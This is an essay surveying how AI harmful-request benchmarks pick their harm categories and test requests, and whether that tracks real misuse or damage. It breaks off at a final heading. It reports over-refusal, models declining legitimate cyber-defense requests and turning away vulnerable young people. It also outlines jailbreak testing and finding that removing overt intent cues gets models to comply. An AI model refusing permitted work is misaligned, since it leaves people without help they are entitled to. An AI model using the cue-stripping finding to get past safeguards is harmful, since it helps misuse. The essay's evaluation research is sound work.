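# How harmful-request benchmarks choose their example harms, and whether those choices track real risk

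## What a harmful-request benchmark is and what it could be compared with

A harmful-request benchmark is a fixed list of requests that an AI model should refuse, together with a rule for scoring the model's answers. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to help with almost anything, but to refuse requests for help with harms such as fraud, hacking, weapons and harassment. The benchmark measures how reliably a model refuses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call such lists "refusal benchmarks" and define them as sets of harmful questions to which the only safe response is a refusal.

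Benchmark scores influence developers' pre-release tests, organisations' guidelines for buying AI systems, and the model cards that describe new models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that people rarely check what these scores measure. The meaning of a score on a harmful-request benchmark depends heavily on which harms its makers chose, because people could make endless harmful requests and a benchmark includes only a few hundred or a few thousand. A high score is reassuring if the chosen requests match the misuse that actually happens, or the misuse that would do the most damage, but it is less clear how useful the score is if the makers chose them because everyone recognises them as bad.

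Seven lists give an idea of the range:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, has 520 requests written by a language model.
- *HarmBench*, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), has 510 requests in seven categories, for comparing attacks on models with defences against them.
- *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), introduced StrongREJECT, 313 requests in six categories with a scoring method that looks at how useful an answer is.
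- *JailbreakBench*, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics.
- *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), has 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories.
- *AIR-Bench 2024*, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), has 5,694 requests in 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies.
- *AILuminate*, by Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), comes from the industry nonprofit MLCommons. Version 1.0 has 24,000 requests in 12 categories; version 0.5 came out in 2024.

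Most of these lists are old by the standards of the field, and the models first tested on them are long out of date, but researchers still use the lists. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which proposes a new way of training models, tests it on AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and AIR-Bench, among others. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pools the first three to build a new test. To check the result on JailbreakBench, the researchers had to remove 45 of its 100 harmful requests because they overlapped with the pool.

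### How a test runs

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada describe a typical run. To find out how far extra training on ordinary data weakens a model's refusals, they sent the model the 440 SORRY-Bench requests and saved its answers. A second language model, the judge model, then read each request with its answer and labelled the answer as help or refusal. From these labels, they calculated the share of requests the model had helped with.

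Labelling each answer as help or refusal is the delicate step. Xie and colleagues' rule for SORRY-Bench counts an answer as help if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. An answer that cheerfully agrees but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) uses a simpler test, in which the judge answers a single yes-or-no question about whether the response refuses. By default, the judge is the model under test.

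An older method searches the answer for stock phrases such as "sorry" instead of using a judge model. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic methods with the majority vote of three experts on 300 pairs of requests and answers. The phrase search agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best judge model agreed 91% of the time. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found, however, that two judge models from different developers, given the same answers, agreed well on whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless request but considerably less well on whether it had given harmful help.

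Seemingly minor settings also change the score. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted answer length could change the results of phrase-matching methods by up to 30%. Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on the same model, with the usual randomness in text generation, and the results varied enough that a lucky run could change a researcher's conclusion.

The arithmetic itself is easy. Take an invented set of ten requests, or items, and two models:

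| Category | Items | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into computers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harassment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Illegal drugs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The refusal rate is the share of items that the model declines to help with, and the failure rate is the share of harmful items that it answers. Both models refused nine out of ten items, so each has a refusal rate of 90% and a failure rate of 10%, even though Model A helped with a fraud and Model B helped with a biological weapon.

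The two rates add up to 100% only when the judge has two labels to choose from. AIR-Bench 2024 has three: 0 for a helpful answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive one, and 1 for a refusal. Zeng and colleagues count only the 1s towards the refusal rate, so an evasive answer lowers that rate as much as a helpful one.

A model that refused every message would score 100% on the invented set, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The benign half of JailbreakBench is for this purpose. If each of the ten invented items had a harmless counterpart, and Model A declined two of these counterparts, its over-refusal rate would be 20%.

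Over-refusal does real harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. On some subjects, refusing even a worrying request can be wrong. The child-safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) described refusals to vulnerable young people as harmful because they miss a chance to offer support.

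### What a refusal rate leaves out

To say how much Model A's failure matters compared with Model B's, one needs to know more about the harms themselves.

Prevalence is how often people make a given kind of harmful request in actual use, and it varies widely between categories. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which sexual content accounts for about 5.9% of queries and self-harm for about 0.05%. Sexual content is therefore more than a hundred times as common in that collection, though a benchmark might well treat the two categories equally.

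Severity is how much damage a harm would do if someone carried it out. Some newer benchmarks grade the severity of each request. *SciHazard* (2026), which covers scientific requests, rates each one from 1 to 5.

Uplift is how much a model's help raises the chance or scale of harm beyond what a person could manage with other sources. Instructions that anyone can find with a search engine provide very little uplift, even if they look alarming. When Mazeika and colleagues assembled HarmBench, they asked whether a model could do "differential harm" beyond what a person could accomplish with a search engine. They made sure that a significant portion of the items met this test, but did not require every item to meet it.

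Execution cost is the money, skill, equipment and time needed to act on an answer. Sending an abusive message takes no special skill or equipment, whereas making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill. *Expected Harm* (Chen et al., 2026) examined the internal activity of language models and found that they encode severity, which drives their refusals, but have no distinguishable representation of execution cost.

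A request can easily rank high on one of these quantities and low on another. A request for the general principles of a nuclear weapon concerns an extremely severe harm, but the answer is in any encyclopedia and almost nobody could act on it. A convincing scam message does much less harm, but the person who asks for one can use it right away.

### One list, several uses

The simplest use of a benchmark is to check whether a model declines harmful requests that are made directly. Developers need to know this, and almost any sensible list of requests is enough to identify a model with no safeguards.

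Robustness researchers use harmful-request benchmarks to study jailbreaking, which means disguising or manipulating requests to see whether a model that normally refuses will comply. They need a common starting list so that their results are comparable, and they call the share of attempts that succeed the attack success rate. HarmBench used this rate to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. The best requests for this purpose are ones that every model refuses when asked directly, since any later success must come from the manipulation. Souly and colleagues selected the requests in StrongREJECT on this basis, checking that the latest models from the major providers refused every one.

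The same choice makes the list close to useless for ranking those models on direct requests, because they would all score near 100%. Souly and colleagues also kept to questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made answers easy to grade and meant that publishing them would not spread dangerous knowledge. Those are good reasons for the rule, but it also favours requests with low uplift, so StrongREJECT is better as a measure of attacks than as a sample of dangerous requests.

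Comparing models requires items on which their results differ and identical test conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because they compare unlike tests or rely on poor measurements. MLCommons designed AILuminate for comparing models. The benchmark converts the percentage of unsafe answers into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference system, so that people without technical training can decide whether to release, buy or permit a product. MLCommons keeps half of the 24,000 requests confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to the test.

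Tuning a model on a benchmark is a legitimate use of it, provided that the developer then measures success on something else. The list can guide training by showing which harmful requests the model still complies with. Mazeika and colleagues developed a training method alongside HarmBench, and they set aside 100 of its 510 items for development and forbade tuning on the other 410. A missing category makes a comparison of models less complete, but gaps matter most in training, because nobody notices the weakness or works on it.

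### Two standards of real risk

There are two things in the world against which one could hold up a list of harms.

One standard a benchmark could be compared with is the misuse that people actually attempt. A list that met this standard would consist mostly of the harmful requests users make most often, in roughly the words they use. Companies and researchers with access to conversation records can make this comparison.

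The other standard is expected damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates it for each route to harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a success causes, then subtracting the harm that would have occurred without AI. A few rare disasters can dominate the total. Expected damage is also much harder to estimate, because the events that contribute most to it have rarely or never happened.

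Benchmark makers do not necessarily claim to meet either standard. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They state that AILuminate's categories describe hazardous content and are not for assessing "the risk of actual harm". The comparison is still fair, because a buyer who sees the grade "Very Good" is likely to read it as a statement about risk.

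The two standards can rank the same models differently. Suppose that people ask for help with fraud ten thousand times for every serious request about a biological weapon. Model A in the invented example is then much worse by attempted misuse. Now suppose that a successful attack with the weapon would do a million times the damage of a successful fraud. Model B is then worse by expected damage, unless the would-be attacker's chance of success is less than a hundredth of the fraudster's. It might be that low, because such an attack is hard to carry out, and Model A would then be worse by both standards. The comparison by expected damage therefore depends on request rates, damage and chances of success that nobody knows well.

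*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes a definition from Google DeepMind's safety work under which "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". A benchmark that included only severe harms in this sense would leave out everyday fraud and harassment. If it chose its examples from attempted misuse instead, it might contain hardly any weapons items.

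A benchmark maker could defend either choice, or a deliberate mixture of the two. Giving every category the same number of requests is harder to defend on grounds of risk, although it is simple and makes category scores easy to compare. AILuminate's confidential set of 12,000 requests follows neither standard, with 1,000 requests each for defamation and weapons of mass destruction.

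## Where the categories of harm come from

Benchmark makers start from a list of harm categories, which researchers call a harm taxonomy. They usually write or collect a set number of requests for each category, so the benchmark is sure to include every harm that has its own category and includes other harms only by accident.

Most benchmark makers work top-down, settling the categories first and then finding requests to fill them. This gives some coverage to every harm they thought of, including harms too rare to have left any record, but the size of a category doesn't indicate how common or damaging the harm is. The alternative is to work bottom-up, sorting observed cases until categories emerge. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk, describes one scheme tied to observed cases, AIAAIC, which is an open collection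 of more than 2,200 AI incidents with its own system of labels. The incidents come from media coverage, so the collection misses harms that journalists ignore, and like any collection of past incidents, it can't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) reviewed how developers build and test models. They found that people frequently base harm taxonomies on existing benchmarks, and recommended observation and studies with real users instead. The benchmarks below mostly confirm this finding, and few of their makers used the recommended methods.

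### Company usage policies

AI companies publish usage policies that tell customers what they may not do with a model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) turned two of these policies, OpenAI's and Meta's for its Llama 2 models, into a benchmark that later researchers call HEx-PHI. They wanted to see whether further training weakens a model's safeguards more for some prohibited uses than for others. They sorted the prohibited uses into 11 categories and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in total. The policies also guided the scoring, because the judge model, GPT-4, received the usage policy along with each request and answer before rating the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5.

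JailbreakBench's ten categories also come from OpenAI's policy. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of its 100 harmful requests and took the other 45 from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. This is presumably why so many of its requests overlapped with those in the later test, which was compiled from older lists.

A company's usage policy lists what the company does not want to be associated with or liable for. The list includes catastrophes, but also many things that are only embarrassing or legally awkward, so gambling or copyright can appear beside weapons. JailbreakBench has separate categories for expert advice and government decision-making, but includes weapons under physical harm. This makes sense for a company, because a lawsuit over bad medical advice is a more ordinary worry than a nerve-gas attack, but readers can't infer the size of a risk from whether it has its own category.

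Usage policies probably reflect some real misuse, since a company can add a rule after seeing users do something it dislikes. But the policies don't include figures, and outsiders can't tell which rules came from experience and which from legal caution.

Benchmarks with other purposes also use categories from these policies. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built BELLS, a test for moderation filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. They drew on the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's policies and earlier research, and aimed to cover both common and high-stakes misuse. Ten of their 11 categories match JailbreakBench's ten, and the eleventh is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

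### Academic taxonomies and merged benchmarks

Academic researchers have less reason to worry about liability, and their taxonomies tend to aim at completeness. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into 6 domains, which are divided into 16 tasks and then 66 categories. The domains include misinformation and malicious use, but also socioeconomic harms such as risky financial practices and labour issues. A scheme this broad has room for diffuse harms that a company might never think to prohibit. However, it is less independent than it looks, because the three sources it credits are a 2023 academic taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, OpenAI's policies and Meta's policies, and it therefore shares some of its material with HEx-PHI.

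SALAD-Bench was built top-down, by filling 66 set categories with questions. Some questions came from existing benchmarks, including AdvBench, and a language model generated more for given categories. Three language models sorted the existing questions into categories, and a label was accepted only when all three agreed. In a sample that people checked, the automatic labels matched the human ones 94.3% of the time. The result was about 21,000 questions, with at least 200 in every category. Even a harm that earlier researchers had neglected could reach 200, because a model could write as many questions as necessary.

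Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench's categories by combining the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets and splitting vague categories, such as "illegal activities", into narrower ones. They then had GPT-4 sort the datasets' requests into the new categories. Four of the researchers reviewed every request that did not fit and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that the list of 44 categories needed no more changes.

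That second stage is bottom-up in form, because the cases could change the categories, but the cases were requests taken from other benchmarks' datasets. If none of the people who made those benchmarks had thought of a particular harm, no leftover request would reveal the gap. A merged taxonomy therefore favors harms that researchers have already written about, and each new merger makes those harms look better established.

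The sorting showed that earlier benchmarks had many requests about fraud, breaking into computer systems, sexual content and social stereotypes. Self-harm had roughly a third as many requests as these categories, and violations of personal data and crimes involving animals were also scarce. Xie and colleagues argued that this was a defect because a failure in a neglected category can be just as severe. They evened out the categories by writing many new requests, and only 26 of the final 440 are identical to an earlier one.

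Xie and colleagues are surely right that self-harm deserved more attention, but the old imbalance may not have been entirely a defect. They describe the favoured categories as "perceived as more prevalent", and if that perception was correct, the imbalance contained a rough estimate of prevalence. Sexual content is far more common than self-harm in the WildChat conversations, so for those two categories the imbalance was at least in the right direction. Making the categories equal discards the estimate without replacing it with a better one.

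### Laws and regulators' codes

Zeng and colleagues built AIR-Bench 2024 because they thought earlier categories relied too much on "previous literature, intuitions, or common sense". They used an existing taxonomy compiled from every risk named in 8 government frameworks from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from 9 companies. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4 broad groups at the top and 314 specific risks at the bottom. Language models drafted requests for each specific risk, and people revised them until there were 5 to 10 good ones. The researchers then added variants of these requests in other styles.

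Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier benchmarks with the 45 mid-level categories of this taxonomy to find out what they had missed. SALAD-Bench covered 32, HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three covered automated decision-making (for instance, deciding who gets a loan), non-consensual nudity or deterring people from taking part in democracy. This is good evidence that the source of the categories determines what a benchmark contains, but not that the benchmark with the widest coverage tracks risk best. Zeng and colleagues note that HarmBench has a unique focus on catastrophic risks, and a benchmark limited to the deadliest harms would cover very few of the 45 categories.

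Categories based on laws favor harms that governments have already named. They include harms from ordinary institutions, such as unfair decisions about credit or jobs, which a researcher thinking of individual criminals would overlook. The 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested refused least often on requests involving advice in regulated industries, automated decision-making and political persuasion. It is also less clear that a model should refuse these requests than requests about weapons, since a bank may lawfully use software to assess loans. The researchers objected that most models gave a decision without adding any caution, but the benchmark's main score is still the refusal rate.

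Pooling documents from several governments also allows a category to enter on the authority of just one of them. Zeng and colleagues list "disrupting social order" among the categories missing from the three earlier benchmarks. The phrase could cover a riot or a peaceful protest, and it is not obvious that every developer should want to add that category.

Yu and colleagues assessed AIR-Bench 2024 against a checklist for safety benchmarks and credited it with making clear whose values define harm. They also noted that its makers acknowledge the need for periodic updates but do not say what risks might emerge outside institutional frameworks. New kinds of misuse nearly always appear before rules against them, so a benchmark built from rules will be late to include the harms that AI makes newly possible.

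The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, is much more selective and names four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, compares 33 systems for screening messages. It measures how often these systems detect harmful content, so its results are not refusal rates. It adopts the code's first three risks as categories and leaves out loss of control as not applicable to this kind of system. Its other eight categories, among them hate speech, self-harm and privacy, came from a review of earlier taxonomies, including those of HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench.

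Because the code singles out society-wide harms, it comes closer than the other sources to the standard of expected damage. But its effect on BELLS-O is limited, because Waibl and colleagues gave each of the 11 categories 100 requests, so the risks that the code names account for 300 of the 1,100 harmful requests. They had also noticed that the effect of treating categories equally depends on how the categories are divided. They complain that some older taxonomies had several entries for cyberattacks but a single entry for assault, drug offences and harassment together.

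### An industry consortium

MLCommons started from a wider range of material than any of these groups. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues spent ten weeks on the taxonomy described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, 50 evaluation datasets and 50 papers, and more than ten sets of community guidelines from industry trust and safety organisations. They also interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the working group.

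Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to categories of harm that met at least one of three criteria: countries widely recognise the activity as illegal, it poses especially high risks to society, or it poses especially high risks to individuals. For the first criterion, they cited a set of model criminal codes for countries recovering from conflict. An explicit test of risk is unusual in this field, but they attached no figures to theirs, and a category could qualify on illegality alone.

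Thirteen categories passed, and version 0.5 had tests for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It did not yet have tests for the other six, which were specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. Vidgen and colleagues called the version preliminary and warned against using it to assess any system's safety. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), they had identified problems that could give a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for the next version.

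That version was AILuminate 1.0, which has 12 categories and tests for all of them. Elections stopped being a separate category and became one of four subjects under specialised advice, along with finance, health and law. Ghosh and colleagues report that the working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) lists Google, Intel, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Qualcomm among the participants, as well as universities and civil society representatives.

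A consensus of this kind selects for harms that no participant objects to including. Ghosh and colleagues name wide adoption as one of their main objectives and conclude that the taxonomy has to be simple and understandable. They present the categories as a minimum for all models in all regions, except for sexual content and specialised advice, which an organisation can leave out if they pose no hazard in its product. There is no evidence that participating companies kept out hazards that their models handle badly, although several of them make the kind of model that the benchmark grades and could have had a motive to do so. Without these companies, the benchmark would be much less likely to become a standard.

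The format of the test also affected the list. AILuminate scores one request and one answer at a time, so MLCommons excluded hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions to show up. It gave bias as an example, and the exclusion doesn't reflect how serious bias is.

The categories have barely changed since. MLCommons now describes AILuminate as a family of benchmarks across the same 12 hazards, with safety tests in English, French and Chinese. The newer *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has 24 requests for each of these hazards except specialised advice, which it leaves out.

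Developers who adopt a standard also adopt its gaps. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small moderation filter whose seven categories are groupings of AILuminate's 12. Its developers excluded elections and disinformation because the part of the standard that would cover them was still unstable.

### Whose judgement of harm

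In all of these sources, a fairly small group of people at a company, government or university decides what is harmful, and other people might not agree with them.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ordinary raters. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 AIR-Bench requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm designed to favor borderline cases then picked 150 of the 62,612 results. One hundred people recruited online rated all 150 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

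The raters broadly agreed with the intended order, and disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These differences were systematic but small. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% with combinations of traits included, while the content of the requests explained about 27%. Raters would probably disagree even less about a typical benchmark, because this selection favoured borderline cases. Waibl and colleagues, for example, restricted BELLS-O to requests that are unambiguously harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues criticise this common practice because they expect models to fail most often on the ambiguous requests in between.

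The raters' points of agreement matter more for assessing risk than their disagreements. They rated requests involving direct and immediate dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, as more harmful than those involving psychological and social harms. These ratings measure how harmful a request seems. A scheme that takes a little money from very many people could do more total damage than an assault and still seem milder. A benchmark that chose its categories by a perfectly fair vote might therefore represent risk rather badly, even if it represented public opinion well.

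One hundred people from one recruitment website also can't represent people in other countries. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. They give this as a reason to use narrow categories, so that each benchmark user can drop those that don't apply. Vidgen and colleagues designed version 0.5 for adults in Western Europe and North America who chat in English. They relied on international norms, hoping the categories would work elsewhere, but said this still needed testing.

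MLCommons allowed AILuminate's main suppliers to produce requests in other languages through machine translation and human revision. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, this approach had known limitations, as did the suppliers' lay understanding of the subject. MLCommons therefore selected Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation based in India, to write Hindi requests about hate and sex-related crimes. It makes sense to start with these categories because an insult that is vicious in one place can be meaningless in another.

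Tattle still wrote its requests under MLCommons' headings. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, also follows the MLCommons taxonomy for compatibility with other research. Sharing a taxonomy lets people compare results across languages. A test built this way can show that a model fails to recognise a local slur, but it can't show that the taxonomy is missing a whole type of harm.

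### The case for written rules

There are still good reasons to take categories from policies and laws. The rules are explicit, so anyone who doubts that a request belongs in the benchmark can look up the rule behind it. People who label answers for AILuminate must apply the written policy regardless of their own views, which makes the labels more consistent. Coverage is also easy to check against a published list. Zeng and colleagues needed such a list to determine that HEx-PHI covered 23 of 45 categories.

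Policies are also useful because developers have already accepted them. Qi and colleagues argued for checking whether a model's technical safeguards match the terms of its contract. If a company forbids its customers to commit fraud with a model and the model readily helps with fraud, we can conclude that the company has failed by its own standard without needing a theory of harm.

Shared rules also make results comparable. The developers of the small moderation filter chose a public standard because verdicts based on improvised categories cannot be compared across systems or cited. The *SalamahBench* paper describes the inconsistencies that arise when each research group uses its own taxonomy.

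These are all reasons to trust the benchmark as a measure of compliance. But that measure is somewhat circular, at least for company policies, because the developer writes the rules, trains the model to follow them and then passes a test based on them. AIR-Bench reduces this problem by pooling many companies' policies with government documents. A larger limitation is that rules only separate what is permitted from what is forbidden, whereas risks differ by orders of magnitude. A list of prohibited categories doesn't show how much more dangerous nerve gas is than gambling.

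A benchmark maker could avoid this problem by taking the categories from written rules and using evidence about misuse or damage to decide how many requests to include in each.

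## How the requests are written and why the same examples recur

Once the makers of a benchmark have settled its categories, they can write requests for each one by hand, have a language model write them, take them from earlier benchmarks or look for them in records of real conversations. AI researchers or their models made up the requests in the lists that researchers reuse most.

### Where the items come from

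AdvBench is the best-known list written by a model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, started with 50 harmful requests of their own. They picked five at random, showed them to an uncensored language model and asked for ten more, then repeated this until the list was complete. This method is fast and almost free, but the result depends heavily on the 50 requests a few researchers thought of. A model that imitates five examples at a time can also easily repeat an idea across rounds.

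Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's requests by hand. Several of them worked from a summary GPT-4 had made of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Each request had to violate laws or norms in a way that "most reasonable people" would not want a public model to help with. The researchers then reviewed the candidates several times, removing or changing requests that people might make for good reasons. For example, a question about a laboratory technique for altering viruses fails this test because the students and researchers who could use the answer probably far outnumber the attackers.

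Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench by hand, but they modelled its 200 standard items, which are short requests with nothing attached, on AdvBench and on a dataset from a 2023 competition. Their contextual items, which come with a document that the model has to use, differ more from earlier lists. To check whether a search engine was less able to replace the model on these items, one of the researchers took 20 random items from each of three lists and spent ten minutes searching Google. The search succeeded for half of the AdvBench sample and for none of the contextual items. One person's search on 20 items is weak evidence, but a difference of ten to zero is unlikely to be chance. Jailbreaks also succeeded considerably more often on the contextual items than on the standard ones, so a list with only standard items would have made the models look safer.

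Real conversations would be a more direct source. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticise the existing lists as short, repetitive, single-message requests in English. They suggest searching collections such as WildChat by hand for users who were seeking harmful information. These records would supply more varied wording, but they need a lot of cleaning. Souly and colleagues examined 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to get harmful answers out of a model. They objected that the collection contained whole conversations instead of single questions, and that it was unfiltered for repetition, vagueness or whether the questions had answers. Ordinary chat records would presumably need the same filtering, and the people doing it could still favour the harms they already recognise.

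### What was wrong with the earlier lists

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a mixture of new and old requests, because they thought researchers were exaggerating how well jailbreaks work. Part of the problem was the quality of the questions in existing benchmarks. Twenty-four of AdvBench's 520 items are about making bombs, and another item is based on a misunderstanding of the kind of terrorism it names. Other lists included a request for a medical diagnosis that leaves out the symptoms and a question about a drug that is legal in many places, which GPT-4 readily answered. Models had written these requests, but people made similar mistakes. One list written by people included a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have in its training data.

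Such items add noise to the score. When a model answers the question about the legal drug, its failure rate goes up even though most developers would see nothing wrong with the answer. A model's response to an item that nobody could answer is no evidence of whether it would give dangerous help.

Souly and colleagues chose six categories that were forbidden in the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the hosting company DeepInfra. They then took 1,311 requests from seven earlier sources and filtered them in five steps:

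- They dropped requests about politics, lobbying and unlawful legal practice, because models almost always answered them.
- They removed near-duplicates.
- They removed requests that any of nine well-known models readily answered.
- They had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the rest into the six categories.
- They read what was left and removed vague or unanswerable requests, along with any whose answers would reveal dangerous or obscure information if published.

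StrongREJECT includes only 92 existing requests, 7% of those the researchers considered. These include 25 of AdvBench's 520 items. The researchers wrote some of StrongREJECT's 221 new items by hand and generated the rest with two language models.

Keeping only requests that models already refuse makes the list much cleaner and suits a test of jailbreaks. But if even one of the nine models answered a harmful request, that model's developer would want to know. By discarding such requests, the researchers removed the evidence of which harms developers have neglected.

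### Why familiar harms win

Bomb-making, hacking, identity theft and illegal drugs are stock examples, meaning harms that recur from benchmark to benchmark because everyone recognises them as harmful. According to the papers, benchmark makers wanted harms that everyone agrees on, that a non-expert can write about, that a judge model can detect and that are safe to publish. No maker says that they prefer familiar harms to serious ones. The claim that these requirements favour familiar requests over consequential ones is mostly an inference, though a stronger one for some requirements than for others.

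Researchers often favour requests that are widely agreed to be harmful. Souly and colleagues required five companies' policies and nine models to agree, and Mazeika and colleagues appealed to the judgment of reasonable people. Beyer and colleagues recommend that jailbreaking datasets include only content that most or all developers consider harmful, because otherwise a model loses points for something its developer deliberately allows. They criticise AdvBench for including questions about drug-related conduct that is illegal only in some places.

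This rule works well for comparing developers fairly, but it limits the list to requests that every developer prohibits. Those include plenty of obvious crimes but few requests that a legitimate user and a malicious one would word in the same way. Such ambiguous requests probably account for a large part of the serious risk in biology and computer security. The set of uses that every developer prohibits can also change quickly. Souly and colleagues mention that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses.

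The explanation based on who writes the items is more speculative. AI researchers wrote HarmBench's items and the 50 requests from which AdvBench grew, although specialists do write the items for some tests of weapons knowledge. Anyone who follows the news can write a request about identity theft, but writing a realistic one about laundering money through trade invoices requires knowing how such schemes work. Non-experts probably fall back on crimes they know from news and films, though the papers do not record how the writers came up with their ideas. AdvBench's 24 items about bombs offer some support, since they make up 5% of the list and presumably nobody planned that share.

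Researchers also need answers that they can grade without much effort. Souly and colleagues chose questions that have factually verifiable answers and are detailed enough for a person to judge the response easily. Mazeika and colleagues counted any clear attempt at the harm as a success, even if, for instance, the code would not work. Neither approach requires much expertise from the grader. This probably disadvantages technical harms, because only an expert can tell a dangerous answer from a confident but useless one.

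Judge models can also refuse to grade. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) used a Claude model to classify 800 answers, but the model declined 34, which Dahir had to label by hand. More alarming content might well cause more such refusals, which would be another practical reason for benchmarks to avoid it.

The need to publish safely leads benchmark designers to choose less consequential requests, and their descriptions of their choices show this almost directly. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues looked for categories that were worrying, but not so sensitive that other researchers would hesitate to publish their methods or the models' answers. They avoided questions with details of child abuse, sexual abuse, torture and murder. Mazeika and colleagues removed information that might help a malicious reader from HarmBench's requests and attached documents. These are responsible precautions,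 but StrongREJECT's one-hour limit on finding an answer also excludes any request whose answer is both dangerous and hard to find.

### How repetitive AdvBench is

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, measured repetition within AdvBench and HarmBench. They used a small language model to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then calculated the similarity of every pair of items within each benchmark, with 1 as the maximum.

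At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's items were near-identical to another item, and over 11% still were at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench's standard items were much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% had a near neighbour, which was still over four times the share in a mathematics sample of the same size.

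Golchin and Wetter regard the comparison with mathematics as lenient, because attacks on a model ought to be more varied than school exercises. That is debatable, since a word problem about trains and one about apples can get quite different embeddings even if they require the same sum, whereas AdvBench's items are all short instructions to do something harmful. The researchers did choose an embedding model that should reduce the effect of similar openings, and the results at 0.95 and 0.99 are striking even without the comparison.

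Golchin and Wetter also listed the most frequent words and phrases in the two benchmarks. They found overt cues, words or phrases that make bad intent obvious, throughout both. Some cues were negative in themselves, such as the names of crimes, and others signalled intent only in context, such as phrases about avoiding detection. Models that refuse nearly all the items in these benchmarks often comply with requests for the same harms when the overt cues are absent. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves so openly, but they base this on how a sensible attacker would behave, not on a sample of real requests.

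### Two very different counts

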